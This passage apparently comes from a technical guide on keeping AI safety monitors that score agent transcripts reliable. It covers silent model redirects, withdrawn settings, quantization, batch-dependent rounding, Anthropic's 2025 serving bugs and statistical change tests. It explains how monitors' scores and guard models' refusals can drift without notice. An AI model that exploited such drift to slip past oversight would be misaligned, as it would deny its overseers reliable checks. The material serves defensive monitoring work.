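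The same name still led to the March model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, according to tests that H_Express described. The testers sent requests with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, and compared the text, logprobs and token counts. The outputs of 03-25 were completely different from those of 05-06, but matched those of an experimental release of the March model. H_Express didn't give the number of prompts or publish the outputs, so outsiders can't check the result. If the result is right, the same name led to different models on two Google platforms.

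Google later redirected the May preview too. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the preview's answers had worsened and now resembled the production version's. A reply confirmed that requests for 05-06 now went to gemini-2.5-pro.

The hosts in these cases disclosed their changes, though sometimes late or only when asked. An operator can catch most announced redirects by reading changelogs and deprecation pages and by checking the model name in each response. If a host changes a model or its serving software without telling anyone, the operator can detect the change only from the outputs.

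### Settings that vendors withdraw or redefine

A pinned name doesn't guarantee that the operator can keep sending the same request. Anthropic has gradually withdrawn temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, which limit the choice of tokens to the more probable ones. Claude Opus 4.1 rejected requests that set both temperature and top_p. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any non-default value of the three settings. API version 2026-10-21 removes the settings for all models, so any request that includes one returns an error. Anthropic advises customers to guide the model through the prompt instead.

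The API version is a date that customers must send with every request, separately from the model name. An operator who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of zero can keep that setting by staying on an earlier API version. This works for only four models on Anthropic's regular service: Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.5 already has a retirement date, and after February 17, 2027, Anthropic could retire any of the others without contradicting its published dates.

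Losing the temperature setting makes a monitor's scores less steady. The monitor in the earlier example always answers 3 at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it answers 8 in 27% of runs on the same transcript, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 5. The operator can average ten answers to reduce the standard deviation from 2.2 to 0.7, but this costs about ten times as much and requires a new threshold.

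A change in what a setting does is harder to notice than a rejected setting, which returns an error. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI replaced its Priority Processing service with a faster one called Fast mode and applied it to all requests already marked "priority", so it handled these requests differently even though customers hadn't changed them.

Defaults can also differ between models. OpenAI's reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, defaulted to "medium" in GPT-5, "none" in GPT-5.1 and "medium" in GPT-5.5. A monitor's operator should therefore set every option explicitly, even where the default is the desired value.

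### What to record with each request

A log of every request lets the operator work out later what changed and when. The table lists what is worth recording with each score.

| Entry | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model name sent, with the platform | Whether the operator requested a snapshot or an alias | Which model answered |
| Model name returned | A redirect or a moved alias, if the host reports it | An unreported change of model, or a change in serving |
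| API version | Which rules applied to the request | Whether the weights or serving software changed |
| Settings | Whether the operator asked for the same temperature, reasoning effort and service tier | Whether the host applied them in the same way |
| Backend identifier, if the host returns one | That the host reports a different configuration | What changed, or that nothing changed if the identifier is the same |
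| Hash of the monitor's instructions | Whether the operator sent the same instructions | What text the host added to them |

The returned name is the most useful entry for catching redirects. The operator's software should compare it with the name the model returned during testing, not with the name in the request, because a request for an alias may correctly return a dated name. If the names differ, the software should discard the score and treat the case as unchecked. This comparison would have caught Google's redirect on the first request after it took effect.

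But the returned name is only the host's report of which model it used. H_Express's group got back a name that seemed to confirm that Vertex AI still served the March model, but they compared outputs anyway because they didn't want to rely on the name.

Operators should record the complete model name, since its form varies by platform. On Amazon Bedrock, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was named anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0. Some newer models on Bedrock need a prefix such as "global." or "us." because AWS serves them from more than one region, and a log that omits the prefix loses information about routing.

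The API version sets the format of requests and responses and is separate from the model version. Microsoft notes that a new model version, such as one with updated weights, doesn't always require a new API version. An unchanged API version is therefore no evidence that the model is the same.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and in practice two different texts never produce the same one. Operators should hash the monitor's standing instructions separately from the transcript, because the transcript changes every time. They should also keep the full text, since nobody can recover a prompt from its hash to run it again.

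It is best to store the text of the monitor's prompt outside the vendor's platform. In June 2025, OpenAI began letting customers save prompts on its servers and call them by an ID, with an optional version number. A log of such a request might contain only the ID, not the instructions the monitor received. A year later, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing the feature.

Suppose a monitor's alarms fall by half in a week, but every entry in the log is the same as before. The operator can rule out an edited prompt, a different setting and any redirect that the host reports. The agents may be behaving better, or the host may have changed something without reporting it. If the operator has kept old transcripts with their scores, rescoring some of them with the monitor can help separate the two explanations, because a change in the agents' behavior can't affect the scores of transcripts from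 before the fall.

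## How serving changes alter the output of unchanged weights

Hosts change the arithmetic that turns a monitor's weights into probabilities, mainly to save memory and time. Some changes make the model compute with different numbers. Others can alter the output only because computers round after almost every step. Bugs in the serving software can do more damage than either kind of change.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

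Developers usually release a model with 16 bits for each weight, often in a format called BF16. Quantization moves each weight to the nearest point on a coarser grid. In a simple version, the software divides the weights into groups and computes, for each weight w,

s = m / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

k = round(w / s)

ŵ = k · s

where m is the largest absolute value in the group, b is the number of bits and s is the step between grid points. The software stores the whole number k for each weight and one step s for the group. The model then computes with ŵ instead of w.

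If the largest value in a group of weights is 0.7, 4-bit quantization stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, where each step is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. A weight of 0.137 is 1.37 steps, which rounds to 1, so the model computes with 0.1, which is 27% too small. At 8 bits, the range is −127 to 127 and the step is about 0.0055. The same weight rounds to 25 steps, or about 0.138, which is off by 0.6%.

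A model can still work with errors of 27% in individual weights because each of its results adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel. Quantization saves the host memory. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) used a model that takes up 54.1 GB at 16 bits, 28.7 GB in an 8-bit version and 16.6 GB in a 4-bit version. The quantized versions kept some parts of the model at 16 bits, so "4-bit" describes only most of the weights.

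Besides the weights, a host can quantize (round) the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes for each request, and the key-value cache, where the model keeps results for tokens it has already read. A monitor that reads a long transcript depends heavily on this cache. A host could therefore truthfully say that it serves the original 16-bit weights even though it has changed the precision of the monitor's computation.

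Rounding activations can also make one customer's result depend on another customer's text, because the rounding step depends on the largest value in the group. If the largest value in the example group were 1.4 instead of 0.7, the 4-bit step would be 0.2, and the weight of 0.137 would become 0.2 instead of 0.1. The software sets the step for weights once, but it may compute a new step for activations in every batch, the set of requests that the machine processes together. One request with unusually large values then makes the rounding coarser for the whole batch.

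In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) studied 180 small text classifiers they had trained and measured how often a text's label changed when the other texts in its batch were swapped. With 8-bit activations and batches of 256 texts, the swap changed about 3.7% of the labels from the most sensitive type of classifier. Fixing the rounding step size in advance removed the dependence on the other texts.

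### Why server load changes an answer

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on how the computer groups the numbers it adds. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1000 + 8 = 1008 to 1010.

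A language model's logits come from very long sums, and the software groups the terms of each sum according to the batch size. When a batch has many requests, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums on its own. When it has only a few, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. This change in grouping changes the last digits of the logits. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the customer doesn't see.

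An unchanged model can answer the same request differently because the server is also handling other customers' requests, which vary. If the server received exactly the same set of requests, it would return exactly the same answers. Many people had blamed the variation on chips finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and getting the same bits every time.

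At temperature zero, a change in the last digits matters only if two tokens are almost equally probable. The software then picks a different token, and the model continues from different text. The lab ran a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The answers diverged further after that, and the most common completion appeared only 78 times.

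The software that produced 1,000 matching answers uses batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and a batch-invariant one adds up each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many requests share the batch. The lab had to rewrite three operations to achieve this. In attention, where the model combines information from earlier tokens, the usual software divides the work into a number of pieces that depends on the load. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so the numbers are grouped the same way under any load.

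Batch-invariant kernels slow the model down, by amounts that vary between tests. The lab's own test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Kasa's group measured 1.3 to 1.5 times the usual delay for large batches. *Exact on Paper*, by the independent researcher Rane (2026), reports a slowdown of only about 4% with the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used inference engine. Even with these kernels, a different chip or software version can still change the results, because it may fix a different order of operations.

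The size of the variation depends on the number format. Kasa's group changed only the batch shape and saw no label change in 226,104 comparisons at 32 bits. In BF16, the same kind of change moved the probability for one text by as much as 56.7 percentage points. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found a similar contrast in text generated by three larger models. In BF16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the twentieth in 25%. At 32 bits, neither token changed in any case.

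A monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a score has hundreds of tokens at which rounding can change the result, while one that gives the score immediately has only one. A single changed word early in the reasoning can lead the monitor to a different conclusion.

An operator who tests a monitor at only one transcript length could wrongly conclude that it is deterministic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and found no variation for inputs of 512 tokens, whatever the batch size. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 also gave no variation, but batches of 8 and 16 altered the gap between the leading tokens in about 54% of steps. The paper attributes the stable combinations of input length and batch size to accidents of one software library on one chip.

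### Changes that should make no difference

Many serving changes leave the output distribution the same in theory. The table separates them from changes that don't.

| Change | Same distribution in exact arithmetic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Yes | Each sum contains the same terms |
| Chip, engine or compiler | Yes, without bugs or different defaults | Only the order and rounding of the sums differ |
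| Prefix caching | Yes | The engine reuses results for text it has already processed |
| Speculative decoding | Yes | The full model corrects the draft |
| Expert routing | Usually | Limits on an expert's load can make other requests matter |
| Quantized weights, activations or cache | No | The model computes with different numbers |
| Approximate search for the top tokens | No | The search can miss a token |

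Speculative decoding is designed to preserve the full model's output distribution, even though a smaller model drafts the tokens. If the draft model gives a proposed token probability d and the full model gives it probability p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/d). After a rejection, the software samples a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds d, with probability proportional to p − d.

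Suppose the monitor that assigns a probability of 0.73 to a 3 and 0.27 to an 8 is served with a draft model that assigns them 0.90 and 0.10. The draft model proposes a 3 in 90% of cases, and the full model accepts 81% of those, or 73% of all cases. The draft model proposes an 8 in the other 10%, and the full model accepts all of them. The remaining 17% of cases are rejected 3s, which the software replaces with 8s. The final output is a 3 in 73% of cases and an 8 in 27%, exactly as it would be without the draft model.

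Rane tested how well such guarantees hold in practice. He ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, switching on one serving feature at a time. Seven of the features, including prefix caching and three kinds of speculative decoding, should not change the output in exact arithmetic. With ordinary kernels, each changed whether the answer was right on 1.47% to 1.78% of the questions. Sending the same questions in a different order did so on 1.72%. The model gave the correct answer, 26, to one word problem in three separate runs, but with prefix caching on, it inserted an extra word partway through and answered 13.

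With batch-invariant kernels, all seven features reproduced the original text on every question. An 8-bit key-value cache still changed 3.91% of the outcomes, and 8-bit weights changed 3.43%. Rounding to fewer bits therefore alters the model's answers by itself, while the seven features altered them only by changing the order in which numbers were added. The test covered one small model on one GPU, but it supports the division in the table.

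Expert routing can turn a tiny rounding difference into a larger difference in output. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. If two experts are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can send the token to the other one, which may compute something different. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lists this routing among the sources of variation that can depend on load. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert takes from each batch, so other customers' requests can push a token to another expert even when there is no rounding difference.

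Changing the chip or the engine regroups the sums again, as in the tests by Cooper's group, where the same weights produced different text on different GPUs. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) traces differences between engines partly to hidden default settings and partly to accumulated rounding. A wrong default is worse for a monitor than rounding because it can shift every score in the same direction.

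Compilers, which translate the model's program into instructions for a chip, can produce different instructions even when the host has changed nothing. Blagojevich and Sunderland describe a vLLM bug report in which the compiler timed several versions of a kernel at start-up and kept one, so two launches could use different arithmetic. They restarted vLLM servers with identical settings and found that between 0 and 22 of 2,400 decisions changed. They suspected that each launch ended up in one of two states, but a third launch matched neither of the first two, and the cause is still unknown. When they ran the llama.cpp engine on one request at a time, it gave identical results after every restart.

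Some customers reach models through an aggregator, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts. Even if the customer pins the model name, the engine, the chip and often the precision depend on which host receives the request. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that pinning a version is not enough if the customer accepts the default routing. The researchers also fixed the host and recorded which host answered each call, and a monitor's operator should do the same.

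### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's postmortem of three bugs that overlapped for several weeks in 2025 is the best public account of serving changes going wrong. None of the bugs changed the weights or would have shown in the model name.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and stayed rare until August 29, when a routine change in load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups probably went there too. A monitor that follows one agent through a long session could therefore have been wrong for most of that session without being wrong in any other.

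About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting was much rarer on cloud platforms, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix did not reach all of Bedrock until September 18.

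The second bug came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to its TPUs, Google's AI chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

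The third bug is the most instructive for a monitor because it could remove the model's most probable answer. Before picking a token, the software selects the most probable candidates, an operation called top-k. Anthropic's models computed probabilities at 16 bits, but the TPU compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to run faster. Different parts of the software could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped altogether. Anthropic had noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround.

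In late August 2025 the company rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper fault in the compiler's approximate version of top-k. The approximation saves time and should make errors only on very improbable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran beforehand and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

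Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and its status report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the problem from August 26 to September 5. The company later found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug and reversed the change for that model on September 12. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

If a monitor assigns a probability of 0.99 to a score of 3, rounding normally wouldn't change its answer. But if the serving software drops 3 from the possible outputs, the monitor has to give another score, even at temperature zero.

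Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group of servers, did not catch the bugs. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the evaluations were too noisy to separate working servers from faulty ones. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading the faulty conversations unless users submitted them. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's load balancing change, because it was routine.

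Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production servers. It also replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one and moved some more steps to 32 bits. It warned that this repair could itself slightly alter which tokens pass the top-p limit, and that a few users might want to adjust that setting. An operator who had calibrated a monitor on a faulty server in early September would have needed to recalibrate it after the fix.

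Anthropic says in the postmortem that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That doesn't rule out rounding differences caused by load, which change individual outputs without necessarily making them worse.

### When only the surrounding software changes

In April 2026 Anthropic investigated another wave of complaints and reached a different conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the model and the API were unaffected, but that the company had changed the software around the model in Claude Code, in its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and in its office product Cowork.

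There were again three changes, at different times:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until April 10.
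- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Calling the model directly through the API, with every setting written out, is safer for a monitor than using a toolkit, even if the toolkit is more convenient. An operator who did this would have kept the same monitor throughout, whereas one who built the monitor with the Agent SDK might not have, although both used the same model name.

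The agents being monitored could also have changed. Claude Code transcripts from early April would have shown agents forgetting their own reasoning and making odd tool choices. A monitor's scores could have risen on these transcripts even if the monitor was working correctly.

### Classifiers, guard models and judges

Few published studies measure how much ordinary changes of precision and engine affect monitors that score agent transcripts when nothing is broken. Most of the evidence comes from related models that also output a label or a score.

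Blagojevich and Sunderland studied the closest equivalent, two decision models from Cloudflare with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Such a model picks one answer from a fixed list, for example whether an agent should call a tool. The pair compared quantized versions with the 16-bit original on 31,275 public questions. For the 27-billion-parameter model they found:

| Version | Decisions changed | Became wrong | Became right | Change in accuracy (points) |
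|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 (0.8%) | 126 | 104 | −0.07 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 (1.7%) | 241 | 208 | −0.11 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 (3.2%) | 436 | 430 | −0.02 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 (4.8%) | 762 | 560 | −0.65 |

The other changed decisions went from one wrong answer to another. Only the last version lost measurable accuracy. The Q4_K_M version had a net loss of only six correct answers, yet it changed a thousand decisions. Switching engines alone changed about 155 of the 16-bit model's decisions, so the engine accounts for part of each figure. The results come from one family of models on one type of chip.

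The table also shows that the number of bits alone doesn't identify a version. One 8-bit version changed twice as many decisions as the other, and the two 4-bit versions differed clearly in accuracy.

Other studies also found that average accuracy changes much less than individual answers do. *HiFA4* (2026) computed attention at 4 bits in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A direct method changed 16% of the model's answers on a large knowledge test, but average accuracy over four tests fell by only 1.1 points. An improved method changed 8% of the answers and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding changed 171 decisions in a much smaller decision model, of which 52 became wrong and 48 became right.

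Khatri's study covers activation probes, a kind of safety monitor in which a small classifier reads a model's internal values instead of its text. He trained 768 probes under one batch size and precision and tested them under others, though on sentiment and spam rather than dangerous behavior. When a probe read the same prompt in both runs, only 0.076% of its classifications changed. When it read text that the model was generating and the two runs had diverged, 12.9% changed, because the probe was classifying different text. An operator who checks a monitor by rerunning an agent would have the same problem, but could avoid it by using stored transcripts.

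In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had hosted models judge the same comparisons ten times at temperature zero on Google Cloud. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13%. Gemini's changes mostly averaged out, so the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten runs. Ayyagari did not isolate the causes, and a large part of the difference between models could come from how Google serves each one. But an operator choosing between two candidate monitors can measure how often each changes its verdicts, and a difference of this size could decide which one to use.

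Guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, would be even more relevant, but there is little evidence about them. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that, in English, Meta's 4-bit guard model produced fewer false positives and scored better on a combined measure of accuracy than the larger version it came from. This doesn't show that quantization is harmless to guards, because the developers must have changed more than the precision. The 4-bit model is seven times smaller, and going from 16 bits to 4 can shrink a model at most fourfold.

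Quantization can weaken a model's refusals even when its general performance changes little. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7% on a medical knowledge test, the smallest loss of any model in the study, while its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) also found quantized versions that kept their general quality but refused much less reliably. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that the damage from quantizing the key-value cache ranged from almost none to a near-total collapse of refusals, depending on the model and the number of bits.

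A model might lose some of its ability to refuse requests but keep its ability to recognize harm, which is the one a monitor needs. Even so, these results are a good reason not to accept a general benchmark as proof that a quantized monitor works.

Automatic counts can exaggerate such effects too. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found that changing the batch size altered 0.51% of safety labels but only 0.14% of labels for general ability. People read 63 of the suspicious cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the rest were reworded refusals that the scoring software had misread.

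### Borderline cases move first

Rounding mostly changes decisions that were already close. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests of the larger model, the original version gave its top answer a probability below 70% on 17.7% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 79% to 99% of the changed decisions, depending on the rounded version. On the 19,233 questions where the original gave its top answer a probability of at least 90%, the 8-bit versions changed no decisions, one 4-bit version changed 4, and the other changed 28.

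Kasa's group proved why this has to be so. Let the margin be the difference between the two highest probabilities, and let D be the total probability that a serving change moves from some answers to others. The top answer can change only if

margin ≤ 2D

The monitor that assigns a probability of 0.73 to the digit 3 and 0.27 to the digit 8 has a margin of 0.46. A serving change would have to move at least 0.23 of probability from the 3 to the 8 to change the monitor's digit, far more than ordinary rounding usually moves.

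But when a monitor uses a threshold, the cases at risk are those with scores near it, even if the model is quite sure of its top answer. If the operator averages the digits, weighted by their probabilities, this monitor's score is about 4.35. With a threshold of 4.4, moving just over 0.01 of probability from the 3 to the 8 is enough to raise an alarm. Counts of changed labels, which most of these studies report, can therefore understate how much a monitor's alarms change.

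Three smaller results from Blagojevich and Sunderland are also unwelcome for monitors. They come from the 9-billion-parameter model:

- On questions with graded answers, 4-bit versions moved the scores toward the middle of the scale, by 0.013 to 0.129 of a point. In a monitor, the same tendency would lower the highest suspicion scores.
- In a test that asked the model to sort customer requests and to notice those that fitted no category, the 4-bit versions changed 2.0% to 2.6% of decisions on the misfits and 0.2% on the ordinary requests. Malicious transcripts are a monitor's misfits.
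- Three of the four quantized versions changed more decisions on long inputs than on short ones, and transcripts of agents are long.

A wide margin protects a label only against small changes in probability. Kasa's group found that padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length, changed about one in five labels in some older types of model, including confident labels. The filler shifted each word's position, so the model received a different input. Newer models that use relative positions did not have this problem, but a changed prompt template or a lost top token can also alter confident scores. If a monitor's clear cases start to change along with its borderline ones, rounding is an unlikely explanation, and the operator should suspect a fault or a different model.

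If a serving change affects only rounding, rechecking the predictions with small margins is enough. Kasa's group used the original settings to recompute the 22% of predictions with the smallest margins and caught all 44 labels that had changed. An operator who runs the model can do the same if the original setup still exists. A customer of a hosted monitor usually has no access to the old setup, but can have a person review the cases that score just below the threshold.

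## Testing an endpoint for change over time

An operator who cannot inspect a host's servers can still test an endpoint by repeatedly sending it the same short requests and comparing the answers with those from the day of calibration. A change test is a statistical test of whether an endpoint's outputs still come from the same distribution as before. The cheapest change tests cost less than three dollars a year per endpoint and need no help from the host.

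The procedure is much the same for every test:

1. Choose a fixed set of probes, meaning short requests that serve only to test the endpoint, and set every option explicitly.
2. Send the probes just before and just after the monitor's validation run. If the two sets of answers differ, the endpoint changed midway and the measured error rates describe a mixture of two systems.
3. Keep collecting baseline answers for several days, to cover busy and quiet hours, because server load alone moves the numbers slightly.
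4. Repeat the probes on a schedule, through the same platform, region and account that the monitor uses.
5. Compare each new set of answers with the baseline, and raise an alarm according to a rule fixed in advance.

The older way to check a model for changes was to rerun a benchmark, which is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

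### Tracking logprobs

If a host returns logprobs, a single token is enough for a sensitive test. In the method Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking, the operator sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, with the logprobs of the most probable candidates. Most hosts that offer logprobs list 20 candidates, while xAI lists 8 and Azure 5.

Load makes the logprobs vary from request to request, so the method compares averages. The distance between the baseline and the new answers is

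S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the average logprob of token i in the baseline, bᵢ is its average in the new answers, and n is the number of different tokens in either set. If a token is missing from one answer's list, the software gives it the lowest logprob on that list.

Suppose a monitor gives the digit 3 an average logprob of −0.31 and the digit 8 an average of −1.31, and a month later the averages are −0.36 and −1.20. The differences are 0.05 and 0.11, so S is 0.08. The probability of the 3 has fallen from 73% to 70%.

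The software uses a permutation test to check whether an S of 0.08 is larger than the logprobs' normal variation would explain. It pools ten baseline answers with ten new ones, then repeatedly splits the pool at random into two groups of ten and recomputes S. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the real split should look like any random one. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the operator has good reason to think the endpoint has changed.

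### How small a change the test can detect

The same group built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how sensitive such tests are. It makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model, some by training it a little further, some by adding random noise to its weights, and some by removing a share of its weights. On 290 copies of five models with up to 8 billion parameters, logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.915, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUC is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger S than comparing the original with itself.

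Logprob tracking detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024 with an AUC of at least 0.9. A rival test that uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions needed the deletion of one weight in 16 to reach the same AUC. Over the whole benchmark, though, the algebra test had an AUC of 0.878, and the two methods' margins of error overlap widely. Logprob tracking has a clearer advantage in price, since at GPT-4.1's prices its hourly probes cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

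At the token prices in the paper, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, and the ten answers needed for a full comparison take ten hours to collect. Running a full comparison every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is still negligible.

The method had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. One step of LoRA changed a small Qwen model's weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. TinyChange also contains no quantized copies, changed engines or edited system prompts, although these are among the most likely changes to a model served under a pinned name. Added noise is its closest substitute for the rounding in quantization, but the AUC doesn't measure the chance of catching a typical serving change.

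### Border inputs

Many hosts return only text. For their endpoints, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most probable first token of the answer.

Ties are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences. If the gap between the logits of two tokens is g, the leading token has the probability

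p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

In an exact tie, g is 0 and each token has a probability of 50%. Suppose a change to the model moves the gap g to 0.01. At temperature 1, the leading token's probability becomes 50.25%, and the operator would need about 160,000 answers to tell this from 50%. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability becomes 99.995%, so an endpoint that used to give either token now almost always gives the same one, and a few answers are enough to detect the change.

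A prompt with a clear winner is useless at low temperature. If the gap is 1 and a change moves it to 1.01, the model gives the same answer before and after. The paper proves this contrast in general. For two tokens, its formula for the strength of the signal relative to the noise reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p)(δ / T)²

where δ measures how strongly the change moves the gap. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 as T falls, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero.

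Rounding makes exact ties between the top logits common, though they would almost never occur if logits could take any value. When there is a tie, variation between runs determines which token the model outputs.

To find border inputs, the operator sends thousands of one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that get more than one answer. If a prompt is equally likely to return either of two answers, three tries will miss it a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time. A fourth try would catch more of these prompts, but by the paper's calculation it is worth the extra requests only if more than 75% of all prompts are border inputs. On most endpoints, finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests. The operator then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record a baseline.

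On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 by sending five prompts three times each. Running this 15-request check every hour costs $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, about the same per request as logprob tracking. For the same yearly cost, the best earlier test that needs only text reached an AUC of 0.61.

### False alarms from tied tokens

The simplest alarm rule for a border input is to raise an alarm whenever the baseline or the new answers contain a token that the other set lacks. If k tokens are tied, with n₁ baseline answers and n₂ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

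k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens and 50 baseline answers, the first term is almost zero. With three new answers, the second term is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so an hourly check could raise six false alarms a day. Ten new answers reduce the bound to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. That still allows 17 false alarms a year from hourly checks, but fewer than one from daily checks.

B3IT needs only three answers per prompt because it averages over five prompts. For each prompt, it computes the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn the baseline shares into the new ones. If the baseline is evenly split between two tokens, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. A change that breaks the tie on all five prompts gives an average of 0.5. If the model hasn't changed, the probability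 of that average is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, provided that the prompts vary independently.

### Checking again and again

A test that rarely raises a false alarm when run once can raise one much more often when an operator repeats it every hour. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 24 independent tests have a 71% chance of at least one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied language models that grade the output of other models. He tried what he describes as the standard industry practice, which is to repeat a test at the 5% level with each new score. This raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

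A stricter rule reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) relates this trade-off to change-point detection, a branch of statistics that dates to the 1950s.

One solution is to keep a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each test by an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. If the endpoint is unchanged, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses this threshold. With α at 1%, the operator raises the alarm when the score reaches 100, however many tests that takes.

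The formula 1 / (2√p) is a standard way to turn a p-value p into an e-value. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, so three of them in a row raise the stake from 1 to 125 and set off the alarm. An unremarkable p-value of 0.64 gives about 0.6 and shrinks the stake.

The guarantee holds only if each e-value averages at most 1 given all the results before it. A small baseline can violate this condition because every later test reuses it, so an unusual baseline looks like a lasting change. That is another reason to collect baseline answers over several days.

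### Comparing whole answers

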